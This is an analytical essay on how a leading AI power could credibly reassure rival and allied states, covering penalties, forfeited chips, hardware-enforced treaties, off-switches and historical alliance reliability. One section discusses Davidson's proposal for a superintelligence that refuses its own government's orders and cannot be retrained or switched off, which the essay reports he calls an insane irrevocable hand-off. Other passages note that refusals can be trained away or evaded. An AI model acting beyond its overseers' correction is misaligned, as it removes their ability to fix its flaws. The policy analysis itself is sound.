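A restrained leader would give up 2 to avoid losing 3. An aggressive leader would be even more willing to do so, because it would also gain the chance to trample the rival later. Raising the sacrifice to 5 would deter only the restrained leader. The sacrifice would have to exceed 13 to deter the aggressive one, so the rival cannot learn from it which kind of leader it faces. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

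The penalty of 12 works better because it applies only if the leader breaks its promise. An aggressive leader would end up with 10 − 12 = −2 by breaking it, so it keeps its word. The rival still cannot tell which kind of leader it faces, but it no longer needs to know. A reducible cost has the same effect if the leader would lose a deposit of 12 by breaking its promise.

Patell and Guest identify one case in which such a penalty would also reveal the leader's intentions. An aggressive leader might fear an early war less than the chance that a rival it left alone would catch up. It would then refuse a heavy enough penalty, while a restrained leader would accept it.

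People do not always judge signals as this theory says they should. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon's *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* reports a survey experiment in which both sunk costs and tied hands affected how members of Israel's parliament judged a state's resolve. Quek asked 1,707 Americans to rate, from 0 to 6, how likely an imaginary country was to carry out a threat of war over territory, after they read that the signal's cost was zero, low or high. For reducible costs, the average rating rose from 3.11 at zero cost to 4.04 at low cost and 4.95 at high cost. None of the other three signals did better at low cost than at zero cost.

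These experiments tested threats, so they are only indirect evidence about promises of restraint. They suggest that a modest deposit might impress foreign officials more than a modest public pledge, and that a large sunk cost might reassure them even though an aggressive AI leader would gladly pay it.

### Growing gains and changing aims

The last row of the table shows what Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. A penalty large enough to deter the leader when it signs may be far too small once its AI has made trampling more rewarding. Money is especially unreliable as a penalty, because a sum that would hurt the United States today might be trivial to an economy that AI had made many times larger.

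Reputation may weaken as a constraint in the same way. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country appeared to gain. Other governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage might hardly need those dealings. Patell and Guest doubt that reputation would stop mattering entirely, since even a dominant state may prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant. They also cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), which found that the prospect of reputational damage can make assurances credible, but they think it would probably not be enough on its own.

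A promise is also hard to believe because the leader's aims may change, which is called the type-shift problem. A new president may want different things, and the current one may grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. No government has held this much power before, so the leader's past conduct is a weak guide to what it would do, and adversaries may assume the worst.

Patell and Guest calculate how much of this doubt a rival could tolerate. Let *c* be the rival's loss from a preventive conflict, *V* its loss if a restrained leader turns aggressive, and *p* the chance that the leader does. The rival's expected loss from holding back is *pV*, so it holds back only if *p* is no more than *c*/*V*. If an aggressive leader would be ten times as bad for the rival as a preventive conflict, the rival can accept at most a 10 percent chance that the leader will change. Over five presidential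 terms, that allows a risk of only about 2 percent per term.

Few governments would have that much confidence in American elections. The problem would remain if China were the leader, because a ruling party can also change its aims, and foreigners would find that change harder to foresee.

### Taking the option away

Patell and Guest also consider foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling impossible or extremely difficult instead of penalizing it. The leader might build AI that lacks the abilities needed for trampling, such as designing new weapons or conducting devastating cyberattacks. Or it might build AI that has those abilities but refuses to use them to threaten another country's survival, even on its government's orders. Neither approach requires guessing how large a penalty must be, and a change of president would matter less.

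The leader would find it very hard to build AI that lacks dangerous abilities or reliably refuses to use them. Such abilities tend to emerge as AI becomes more capable in general, and users have repeatedly found ways around refusals. Rivals would also have to verify that the systems they knew about were safe and that the leader had no secret ones. A system that refused to design weapons might still make discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help to build a successor that would not refuse. Rules strict enough to prevent all this might also block much useful science, leaving the leader with fewer medicines and less growth to offer weaker states.

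### How much reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest accept that a leader would struggle to reassure a rival that was certain the leader was hostile and would become dominant. But they think real governments would be much less sure. A rival might doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to gain one, or that the United States would use it to override others' interests. The leader would then need only to reduce the rival's fear below the level at which war looks worthwhile.

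Suppose China sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 percent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then use it to trample China. The overall chance of being trampled is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 15 percent. If China would tolerate 10 percent, the United States needs only to reduce the last figure from 50 percent to about 33 percent, and a package of imperfect measures might achieve that. The promise might not have to last forever either, because China may expect to catch up or find another source of strength.

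This is a good reply to the claim that reassurance is hopeless, but it could weaken over time. If AI kept improving and the American lead kept growing, China would become surer that a decisive advantage was possible and that the United States would get it. If China put each likelihood at 90 percent, the chance of trampling would have to fall to about one in eight.

The reply also concerns only whether a rival would attack. China could trust the leader enough not to start a war but still refuse to give up its own AI programme, which would require far more trust. Japan and the Netherlands would need similar trust before they gave up a fallback or their control of vital supplies. While the leader still needed them, they could demand penalties and deposits, but Kenya could not.

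## What assurances an AI leader could offer

An AI leader could pass a law next year to help weaker states believe its promises, but chips that can enforce a treaty may take several years to develop. The quick measures are also the easiest to reverse, because the leader's own government controls them. Patell and Guest sketch most of the options for an American leader that wants to calm its adversaries. Several would also matter to allies such as Japan, and a few to countries such as Kenya.

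### Statements and laws

The leader could begin by pledging to respect other countries' sovereignty, as the United States already has in the UN Charter and the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China. Such pledges are easy to make, and a president could quickly abandon them. Patell and Guest still see some value in regular talks. A Chinese official who met American counterparts every few months might notice if their aims changed, and the Americans would learn whether their other measures were working. Appointing cautious people to senior military posts would add a little more evidence of the leader's intentions, although nobody has a record of showing restraint with this much power.

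Legislation would be harder to abandon. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress require the president to consult it before any first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation, with or without nuclear weapons. At present a president can order limited attacks and continue them for 60 days without Congress's approval, but must report them to Congress within 48 hours. Presidents have also read these rules narrowly. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities".

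An attack by AI could fall outside a badly written law. The War Powers Consultation Act, a 2014 bill that Congress never passed, would have covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A cyberattack run by AI might involve no soldiers and finish in an hour. It might also count as covert action, which a president can sometimes disclose to only eight members of Congress, or to the intelligence committees afterwards "in a timely fashion". A useful law would have to cover both brief attacks without soldiers and covert action.

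The leader would give up some speed and secrecy. Foreign governments could read the law, but they could not know whether a president would obey it, and a later Congress could repeal it. Japan and the Netherlands, which can lobby Congress, would probably find the law more reassuring than China would. A Chinese planner would worry about what a president could do secretly in the first hour.

Patell and Guest propose a related change to special access programmes, the Pentagon's arrangements for its most secret weapons. The defence secretary can restrict reports on some of these programmes to a few senior members and staff of the relevant congressional committees. If Congress barred this for weapons developed with AI, more people would be able to object. The change might also alarm rivals, who could take it as a sign that such weapons were coming.

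### Limits written into the AI

AI developers write documents, usually called model specs or constitutions, that define how they intend their systems to behave, and train the systems to follow them. An American government could ask its companies to add respect for other countries' sovereignty to these documents, so that a model would refuse to help overthrow a foreign government. The government would give up little by doing this as long as it did not want such help.

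Anyone could read a published spec, but a foreign government would find it much harder to check how the model behaved. Training sometimes fails to produce the intended behaviour, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply train its refusals away. China would therefore need to know that the copy inside the Pentagon was the same as the one its experts had tested. Patell and Guest suggest that the government publish its procedure for changing a spec, audit any removal of the sovereignty clause and limit access to unrestricted copies. These rules would slow a change and make it more visible, but they would not prevent it.

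Washington has recently resisted much smaller limits. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the government would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). An appeals court upheld the designation in September. The majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). A government that takes this view is unlikely to welcome a model that protects foreigners by refusing its orders.

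*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes AI agents that obey their government except where an instruction would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, the agent would reason about the treaty's text and decide whether the action was lawful. The proposal takes law-following AI, the subject of *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), and extends it to agreements between states.

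A weaker state would have a say in the treaty's wording, whereas a developer can rewrite a model spec on its own. The treaty could forbid attacks on power grids and support for coups. It could also require the leader's agents to keep delivering benefits the leader had promised, which would matter most to Kenya or Indonesia. Inspectors might be able to check how the leader had built its agents without seeing every order it gave them.

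*Mind The Gap* (2026) places the technical gap in the assumption that an AI can reflect on a legal question and then refuse an illegal action. Governments would also disagree about what the treaty meant. An American agent might think it lawful to disable a criminal gang's servers in Russia, and the Russian government might call that an attack. The leader could escape its commitment by retraining its agents, withdrawing from the treaty if the text allowed it, or giving the job to people.

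### Chips with built-in limits

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would build the limits into AI chips. A second processor, sealed with the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, would monitor what the chip computed. It could certify that the chip had not helped train a model above an agreed size, or it could block such training.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series of reports on this technology, describe two kinds of agreement. In a verification agreement, the chips only produce evidence, and a state that stops supplying it can expect the others to retaliate. In a ruleset agreement, the chips enforce the rules themselves and accept new ones only if all members, or a large majority, have cryptographically signed the update, so the leader could not free itself from the rules by passing a law.

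Every member would first have to trust the chips. Some experts suspect that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and China would fear that the chips had been weakened too. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for the chip, which would lock if the two processors disagreed. Indonesia could trust the result without trusting either bloc, as long as it did not expect them to collude. In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, this duplication would raise the cost of the security features from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's cost.

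Inspectors would also take finished chips apart to look for tampering. If they tested one chip in a thousand and always recognised a compromised one, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one if 1,000 chips were compromised, a 99 percent chance if 5,000 were, and only a 1 percent chance if ten were. Testing would therefore be good at exposing preparations for a large secret training run but poor at preventing the theft of a finished model, for which one compromised chip might be enough.

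A ruleset would be difficult to write, because harm often depends on what people do with a result, which the chip cannot detect. It could also fail dangerously if one state secretly learned to break the chips and then blocked any update, since that state alone would be free of the rules. Aarne and Petrie think a verification agreement would probably be more stable, because each side could abandon its own limits as soon as it caught the other cheating.

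A state would stay in such an agreement if cheating were worth less to it than the present balance. Suppose the present balance is worth 1, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If cheating first gave the state a 75 percent chance of winning, cheating would be worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125. An 11 percent risk of catastrophe would reduce that to about 1, which is close to the 10 percent threshold that Aarne and Petrie reach with their own model. But a leader that put its chance of winning at 95 percent would keep to the agreement only if it saw a risk of at least about 30 percent. The agreement would therefore be least stable when the leader was most confident of winning, which is also when weaker states would need it most.

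### Keeping the balance or protecting sovereignty

Aarne and Petrie distinguish balance-of-power guarantees, which would stop the leader from getting much further ahead, from sovereignty guarantees, which would let it pull ahead but protect other states from attack.

Suppose the United States has 100 units of AI capability and China has 60. Under a balance-of-power guarantee, the United States could grow to 1,000 only if China could reach about 600, perhaps because the two countries shared their best models. Under a sovereignty guarantee, the United States could reach 10,000 while China reached 200, provided that the United States built no attack drones and no missile shield able to stop Chinese retaliation. Either guarantee would protect China from invasion, but only the balance-of-power guarantee would let it keep much influence over trade, Taiwan or the terms of the next agreement.

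The sovereignty guarantee would also be harder to keep up to date. Negotiators can restrict missile defences, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972, but they cannot list technologies that nobody has invented yet. If American AI later found a new way to track submarines, China would have to ask a state fifty times as capable to amend the treaty. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect states that are behind to press for a balance of power while they still have leverage. A leader would much prefer to guarantee sovereignty because it could then keep most of the gains from its lead.

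To try to preserve the balance, states could cap the size of training runs, although better algorithms would gradually make the cap less effective. They could also limit each country's total computing power, which would require tracking chips but no new hardware. Or each bloc could issue operating licences for the other's chips and stop renewing them if the other raced ahead. Aarne and Petrie compare this veto to a milder version of the sabotage threats that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe. China might use the veto to demand a slower pace or a share of the technology.

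Kenya has no military balance with the United States to preserve, so it would gain more from a sovereignty guarantee. A promise to leave other countries' nuclear deterrents intact would do nothing for Kenya, which has none, or for Japan, which relies on the United States' deterrent. Both would need a promise that also covered drones, cyberattacks and other non-nuclear weapons.

### Forfeits and off-switches

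The leader could place something valuable where others could seize it. Patell and Guest think AI chips are a promising choice. The United States would house many of them in a country it had little control over and use them remotely. The host could confiscate or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. Money would be less suitable, because the leader would expect it back on some date and could wait until then to attack. It could leave the chips abroad indefinitely and keep using them.

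Other governments could count the chips and watch the buildings that house them. The leader would accept some risk of spying, and of blackmail by the host country. The deposit would also have to grow with the leader's economy. If nine-tenths of its chips were at home, losing the tenth held abroad might not deter it from breaking its commitments. Patell and Guest mention historical artefacts as another possible deposit, since AI would not make them more plentiful.

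A leader with a large military advantage might take back its chips from the host country by force. It would have to attack the host and the state it meant to betray at the same moment, because the host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw the other attack begin. This makes betrayal harder, but it also makes the host a target, and few small countries would want that role.

A penalty could also take effect automatically. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a "snapback" rule, under which one participant's complaint started a countdown and UN sanctions returned at the end of it unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result. A device that cut power to the leader's military data centres if the leader struck first would leave less room for dispute. But an enemy might trigger it with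 false evidence, so the leader would want a way to override it, which would weaken the assurance.

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group wrote the AI 2027 scenario, would give rivals the power to shut down each other's AI systems. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he describes Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until about 2040. New American data centres would go to Mongolia, within China's reach, and new Chinese ones to Canada, within America's. Each side's chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other. Kokotajlo's group gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

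Such switches would have to work quickly. Plan A lets computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033, which would make any later burst of AI self-improvement about 25 times faster, according to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. A process that would have taken a year could then take two weeks. If inspectors took several days to detect cheating, the cheater might by then have copied its new models elsewhere and sent troops to guard its data centres.

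China might also decide not to press the switch, because if it destroyed American data centres, it would expect to lose its own. Its fear of retaliation would then protect the United States even if the United States had broken the agreement. Forethought adds that China would end up relatively weaker. Each country would keep some older chips in storage, and the United States has many more of them, so China's computing power would fall from about half of America's to a tenth.

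An ally would have even more reason to hesitate. Suppose Britain could disable American data centres and Washington cut off its access to the best models. If Britain disabled the data centres, it would make an enemy of its main protector and might shut down services its own banks and hospitals needed. Washington would know this and might ignore the threat. One proposed remedy is to let reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval, but a false alarm could then wreck much of the world economy.

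### Weapons that work only in defence

Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", a term from the engineer Eric Drexler for weapons with built-in limits on attack. A missile might arm itself only after detecting an enemy strike, or switch itself off on entering another country's airspace. The United States already puts electronic locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use. Those locks restrain individual officers, but an active shield would have to restrain the whole government.

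A location limit is the simpler of the two, because the weapon only has to detect its own position. A missile that stays locked until an attack has to detect whether one has happened, and both sides would have reason to deceive its sensors. The leader might fake an attack to unlock its weapons, while a rival might hide a real one to keep them locked. Each side might also propose tests for an attack that it secretly knew how to fool.

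The leader could limit its weapons to defense, but it would give up the ability to strike first, and sometimes the ability to strike back at bases abroad. Its rivals would have to inspect the weapons closely and confirm that it was not also building weapons without those limits. A few defensive drones would not reassure them if the rest of the arsenal could still attack. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) predicts severe political obstacles to detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. China and Russia would value such limits most, but they would have the most trouble getting inspectors near American missiles.

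### Guaranteed access to frontier models

Australia has reason to fear another cut-off like the one in June 2026, though it does not fear an American invasion. A contract with Anthropic would not have prevented that cut-off, because the American government ordered it. Data centres in Australia would give the country something to bargain with, but the models in them could still depend on updates and permissions from the United States.

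Aarne and Petrie describe a stronger arrangement, in which the leader would send an encrypted model to another country's flexHEG chips. That country could run the model privately but could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards, and the leader could not take the model back. Members could also agree on a basic set of permitted uses that no later rule could block, such as running a model that inspectors had found safe.

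If the leader delivered its models to a partner on secure chips, it could no longer cut the partner off for misbehaving, and it would have to trust the chips to protect its most valuable secrets. In return, it could charge a market price. The receiving country could check every day that the promise was being kept by using the model. But the guarantee would cover only models already delivered, and in a period of rapid progress an old model might soon be inadequate against new cyberattacks. A rule barring the leader from using any new model before sharing it would solve this problem, but Aarne and Petrie think the rule would probably require a trusted third party to hold the model.

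Allies would gain the most from guaranteed access to the leader's models. Kenya would benefit too, if someone paid for the chips and electricity. China would gain much less, since it has good models of its own and mainly fears what the leader might do with better ones.

### A superintelligence that refuses

Tom Davidson's plan for US allies, published by Forethought, has a second stage in case they cannot stay economically or militarily strong. They would use their remaining leverage to insist that superintelligence built by American companies refuse to help crush other countries. The United States could still become far richer than everyone else, but its AI would never attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Davidson also suggests training the AI to give allies equal access to frontier models.

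Davidson thinks the United States might accept because it has little interest in seizing other countries. It would give up the option of doing so and gain economic cooperation, and its rivals would have less reason to attack its data centres or threaten nuclear war.

Davidson himself raises the most serious objection. The United States would be bound only if it could not retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it with a stronger one, pass laws against it or bomb its data centres. That would mean permanently giving the AI military and political power, which Davidson calls "an insane degree of irrevocable hand-off to AI". If the AI had a flaw, nobody could correct it, which would also endanger the countries that had asked for the promise.

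Inspectors would have to establish that no group of people, with whatever other AI they had, could ever overpower the AI, and inspecting its training would not be enough to show this. Davidson compares the task to predicting "who would win this civil war". A reader replying to *Tom Davidson's Shortform*, where he also posted the plan, doubted that a hand-off could come early enough to reassure allies and late enough to be safe. The reader conceded that countries might hand over control anyway, to defend themselves against other AI.

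Davidson expects a gradual transfer of control, with no clear point at which people could no longer take it back. Even if the AI's refusals could be removed, other states would have some warning if removal took months and left evidence. Davidson wants allies to start now by demanding to see the model specs of powerful AI used in the American government.

### What inspectors could miss

Inspectors could test the AI systems the leader declared, although the leader would want to keep its methods secret. They would have to find undeclared systems mostly by looking for computing power, which the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes as one of the most promising things to verify.

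A large data centre is hard to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends infrared satellite images, suppliers' records and visits during construction to look for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors already do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds financial intelligence, which could be ready within a year, and tracking the hundreds or thousands of experts able to contribute to frontier AI or chipmaking. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms, including some for finding covert projects.

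Supporters of Plan A are optimistic about these methods. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the United States could be confident it had located at least 98.5 percent of China's chips. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the agreement.

These figures are less comforting for a state that has to trust a leader. Under Plan A, everybody's declared AI would advance slowly, so a small secret project would have a long way to go. But a leader that promised only restraint would already have extremely capable models, and it could secretly run an unrestricted copy on far fewer chips than it had needed for training. If it owned 20 million chips and 1.5 percent were unaccounted for, it would have 300,000 available for this.

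Patell and Guest consider requiring each AI to refuse to help build a successor that lacks the limits. Nobody knows how to make such a rule last through many generations of AI. If it did last, it could also preserve a mistake, since developers rely on being able to change an AI's goals when something goes wrong.

Ordinary scientific research could undermine the limits too, since a sensor invented to count whales might also find submarines. The leader would give up less by accepting limits on deploying finished weapons than by accepting a ban on all such research, but other states might discover a violation only after the leader had built the weapons.

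### How the measures compare

The ranks below are rough judgements, with 1 the best. Credibility is ranked on the assumption that the leader carries out the measure as designed, and feasibility is ranked for late 2026.

| Measure | Credibility | Feasibility | Whom it would reassure most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence that refuses to crush others | 1 | 10 | All weaker states, if it worked safely |
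| Chips that enforce shared rules | 2 | 7 | China and Russia |
| Model copies the leader cannot recall | 3 | 5 | Allies, then Kenya and Indonesia |
| AI chips held abroad as a forfeit | 4 | 4 | China and Russia; allies if they are the hosts |
| Off-switches held by others | 5 | 8 | China |
| Weapons that work only in defence | 6 | 9 | China and Russia |
| Treaty-following AI | 7 | 6 | Kenya and Indonesia |
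| Law on first strikes | 8 | 3 | Allies |
| Sovereignty in model specs | 9 | 2 | Kenya and Indonesia, slightly |
| Declarations and diplomacy | 10 | 1 | Allies that already trust the leader |

Off-switches are a weaker assurance than chips the leader places in another state as a forfeit, because a state that used an off-switch would probably lose its own data centres too. A state hosting the chips could seize them with less damage to itself, at least if the leader was busy fighting someone else.

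Chips that the leader would forfeit and models that it could not recall are the best compromise between credibility and feasibility. American companies already build data centres abroad, so the leader could put more of its new capacity in places it did not control without needing new technology. It could also give allies sealed copies of slightly older models while engineers improved the hardware. Neither step would persuade China to close its own AI programme, but a large forfeit might make a preventive attack seem less necessary.

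China could demand a forfeit in exchange for leaving the leader's project alone, and the Netherlands could ask for a copy of the model with each delivery of machines. Kenya has nothing comparable to trade. It would depend on measures that cover every country by default, such as a treaty open to all or a sovereignty clause in a model spec, and on stronger states insisting that those measures stay in place.

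## Whether past security guarantees held

No AI leader has yet placed chips abroad that it would forfeit if it broke its promises, so weaker states would judge one partly by how well states have kept ordinary promises. Security guarantees concern attacks by a third party, while negative assurances concern the strong state's own conduct. Japan might want both a guarantee against China and an assurance from the United States, and it could get the guarantee without the assurance.

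### How often allies fought as promised

Political scientists measure the reliability of guarantees by checking what states did in wars where a treaty obliged them to act. Early studies found that allies joined only about a quarter of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, objected that many of the absent allies had never promised to fight. Some pacts require only neutrality or consultation, and others apply only to certain enemies. The United States, for example, limited its Southeast Asia Treaty Organization commitment to communist aggression, so the treaty did not oblige it to help Pakistan against India in 1971. Leeds and colleagues compared each state's behaviour with what its treaty required and concluded that states had kept their promises 74.5 percent of the time.

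Their data ended with the Second World War. In 2018 Berkemeier and Fuhrmann applied the same method to the years from 1816 to 2003 and found that allies kept only 50 percent of their commitments, or 41 percent for defence pacts alone. Figures in Storm's *Measuring alliance reliability* (2023), a report for Norway's defence research establishment, imply that the drop came after 1945, with allies keeping about 36 of 59 defence commitments before then but only 6 of 43 afterwards.

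| Estimate | Period | Promises counted | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early studies | Mostly 1816–1965 | All alliances | About 25% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945 | What each treaty required | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | What each treaty required | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Defence pacts only | 41% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1945–2003 | Defence pacts only | 14% |

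The newest estimate is more favourable. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, found that states honoured about two-thirds of the alliances triggered by wars over two centuries. They found lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but trace this to a few closely related cases. One war can produce many cases, because each treaty it triggers counts separately.

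All these figures probably understate how well guarantees work, because they leave out every alliance that prevented a war. Suppose, as an invented example, that 800 of 1,000 alliances would keep their promises and 200 would not. Enemies can partly tell them apart, so they attack members of 1 percent of the reliable alliances and 16 percent of the unreliable ones. Allies then help in 8 wars and stay away in 32. A researcher who looked only at wars would find that allies kept their promises 20 percent of the time, although 80 percent of alliances were reliable. Storm reports that wars tested only 19 percent of the defence alliances active after 1945, compared with 53 percent of those active before. NATO is not among the tested alliances, because the only attack that led its members to invoke their defence clause, in September 2001, came from a terrorist group.

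The coding is also strict, treating a promise as kept only if the ally goes to war. Weapons, money and naval escorts don't count. By this standard the United States failed all five of its tests between 1945 and 2003. Two of the five came from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, both of which it had promised to defend. Another was the 1958 crisis over islands held by Taiwan, in which most people would say the American guarantee worked. China shelled the islands, but the American navy escorted supply ships most of the way there, and Taiwan kept the islands.

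The broken promises still help show which states are less reliable. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds found that powerful states broke their commitments more often, since doing so harmed them less. States whose power or political institutions had changed since they signed were also less reliable. An AI leader would be powerful, and its power would be changing faster than that of any state in her data.

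Leeds also found that democracies were more reliable, which would favour Amodei's coalition. But the political scientists Mark Nieman and Doug Gibler argue that democracies are no more reliable than other states in equally dangerous surroundings. They find that allies are most likely to abandon commitments when their surroundings are dangerous. If they are right, an AI leader's guarantee would be least reliable in a tense race with a rival, even if the leader were a democracy.

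### Whether nuclear umbrellas deter attack

Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*, found that a formal alliance with a nuclear power was one of the best protections a state could have, and worked much better than an ordinary alliance. They also identified 23 publicly known cases between 1945 and 2000 in which a state stationed nuclear weapons abroad, and found that the hosts were about as likely to be attacked as states without such weapons.

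Stationing weapons abroad is mainly a sunk cost, while a public treaty ties a government's hands because it would lose credibility if it did nothing. The finding therefore agrees with Patell and Guest's preference for penalties over sacrifices, although it concerns threats to enemies and not promises of restraint. It is weakened by the fact that nuclear powers chose where to send their weapons. If they sent them to the allies in most danger, the weapons may have helped even though the comparison doesn't show it. Most hosts also had a treaty already, so the weapons had less to add. For Japan or Poland, a public treaty promising AI-powered defence might be more valuable than a base full of American drones.

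Deterring an enemy is easier than reassuring an ally. Sukin's *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* cites Denis Healey, Britain's defence minister from 1964 to 1970, who said that a 5 percent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that NATO's European members needed 95 percent to feel reassured. Even a small chance of retaliation alarms an attacker because it may lose its cities, and even a small doubt about the guarantee alarms an ally because it may lose its independence. A guarantee can therefore work for decades while the states under it keep asking for more reassurance.

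### Whether guarantees stop allies from building bombs

An ally that trusts its protector has less need for its own nuclear weapons. Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, tested this with a statistical analysis of many countries and a detailed history of South Korea's decisions from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They found that guarantees made the states that received them significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons. An AI leader would similarly hope that allies under its protection would not build rival models.

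*In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (Ladha 2017) points out that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all took steps towards building nuclear weapons during the Cold War, although each had an American security guarantee. After President Nixon withdrew about 20,000 of the American troops stationed in South Korea in 1971, President Park Chung-hee started a secret nuclear weapons project. When American officials discovered it, they warned that the whole relationship was at stake, and in 1976 Park gave up the French plant that would have supplied the plutonium.

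West Germany had a similar experience. Konrad Adenauer, the chancellor until 1963, doubted that American troops would stay, and in 1957 and 1958 his government secretly negotiated with France and Italy to develop nuclear weapons together. Jervis thought that NATO had satisfied most of West Germany's need for security and status, but Gene Gerzhoy argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) that the United States made it give up its nuclear ambitions by threatening to withdraw American protection. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and ratified it in 1975.

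In Gerzhoy's argument, coercion depended on reassurance, because the American threat to leave worked only if West Germany believed that the Americans would otherwise stay. The threat also depended on West Germany having nobody else to protect it from the Soviet army. Under an AI settlement, the leader could treat Japan the same way by offering protection against China, waiting until Japan relied on it, and then making it conditional on closing a Japanese AI project.

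Neither American promises nor American pressure could persuade France to forgo nuclear weapons. In 1956 the United States forced France and Britain to abandon their attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal, while the Soviet Union hinted at rocket strikes on both. French governments concluded that American and French interests could diverge in a crisis. France tested its first bomb in 1960, eight years after Britain. In 1961 Charles de Gaulle asked President Kennedy whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris, a doubt that no treaty could fully remove. The United States also had little leverage over France, because it could hardly defend West Germany without also protecting France behind it.

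The French bomb was a successful hedge. France stayed in the alliance, kept its American guarantee and gained a fallback in case that guarantee failed. A European coalition with its own frontier model might hope to do the same, but it would need Nvidia's chips, whereas de Gaulle did not have to buy the essential parts of his bomb from the United States.

### South Korea's doubts

Most of these arguments assume that a more believable guarantee reassures an ally. The political scientist Lauren Sukin questioned this with survey experiments in South Korea in 2018 and 2019, which she describes in *Yongusil 103* (Sukin 2021), an article for the website Sino-NK. In the 2019 survey, 58 percent of respondents who were told nothing about the American nuclear umbrella supported South Korea having its own nuclear weapons. Support was 71 percent among those who read that the United States would be very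 likely to answer a North Korean nuclear attack with nuclear weapons.

Sukin explains this as fear of unwanted use. A majority of respondents thought the United States would draw South Korea into a conflict it could otherwise avoid, and some wanted a bomb "to contain the United States". People who opposed the use of nuclear weapons were the most likely to react this way. They wanted Seoul to decide whether to use them, and more respondents trusted their own government than the American one to make that decision responsibly. Among supporters of a South Korean bomb, 72 percent still supported it after reading that sanctions would certainly follow.

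An AI leader could provoke the same fear. If it defended its members with drones and cyberweapons that responded within seconds, South Koreans might fully trust the protection and still worry that the leader's weapons would start a war involving South Korea. A share in the decision to use those weapons might reassure them more than a stronger promise of protection.

Kim and Jeong (2025), in *Preventive Nuclearization*, explain South Korean support for a nuclear bomb differently. They see a commitment problem inside the alliance, since South Koreans trust the US guarantee today but doubt that it will last. In a 2023 survey, 90 percent of South Koreans expected the United States to respond militarily to a North Korean nuclear attack, though only 34 percent expected it to use nuclear weapons. In another survey that year, 61 percent of respondents thought China was likely to overtake the United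 States as the world's leading power. Support for a bomb was higher among people who worried about such shifts and were pessimistic about relations with the North.

Their evidence is correlational and Sukin's is experimental, but the two explanations are compatible. The first explanation would be weaker if the guarantor's power were rising. An AI leader could certainly protect South Korea in ten years, so South Koreans would instead have to ask whether it would still want to once it no longer needed their memory chips.

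Events in 2026 gave allies more reason to question American security guarantees. In August President Trump ordered the Pentagon to scale back joint exercises with South Korea, after saying that it had declined to help denuclearise Iran, according to ABC News' *Trump orders Pentagon to scale back joint exercises with South Korea* (2026). The main exercise ended on 21 August, six days early, as CNA reported in *US, South Korea to cut length, scope of military drills* (2026). The president had reduced support against North Korea because of a dispute over Iran, which matters more than the lost days of training. A partner in an AI settlement could likewise lose support because of a dispute over trade or a vote at the United Nations.

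South Korean public support for nuclear weapons was already high. The Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, has found majority support in every survey since 2010, with a peak of 76.2 percent. Gallup Korea found 65 percent support in late August 2026, and 60 percent among the ruling party's supporters, as Kim Da-woon (2026) reported in *"우리나라도 핵무장 해야" 국민 65%가 찬성*. In December a survey of 24 countries and regions by Sukin's team put South Korean support at 69 percent, according to Edaily's *핵 금기 지지 73%인데 핵 보복도 용인* (2026).

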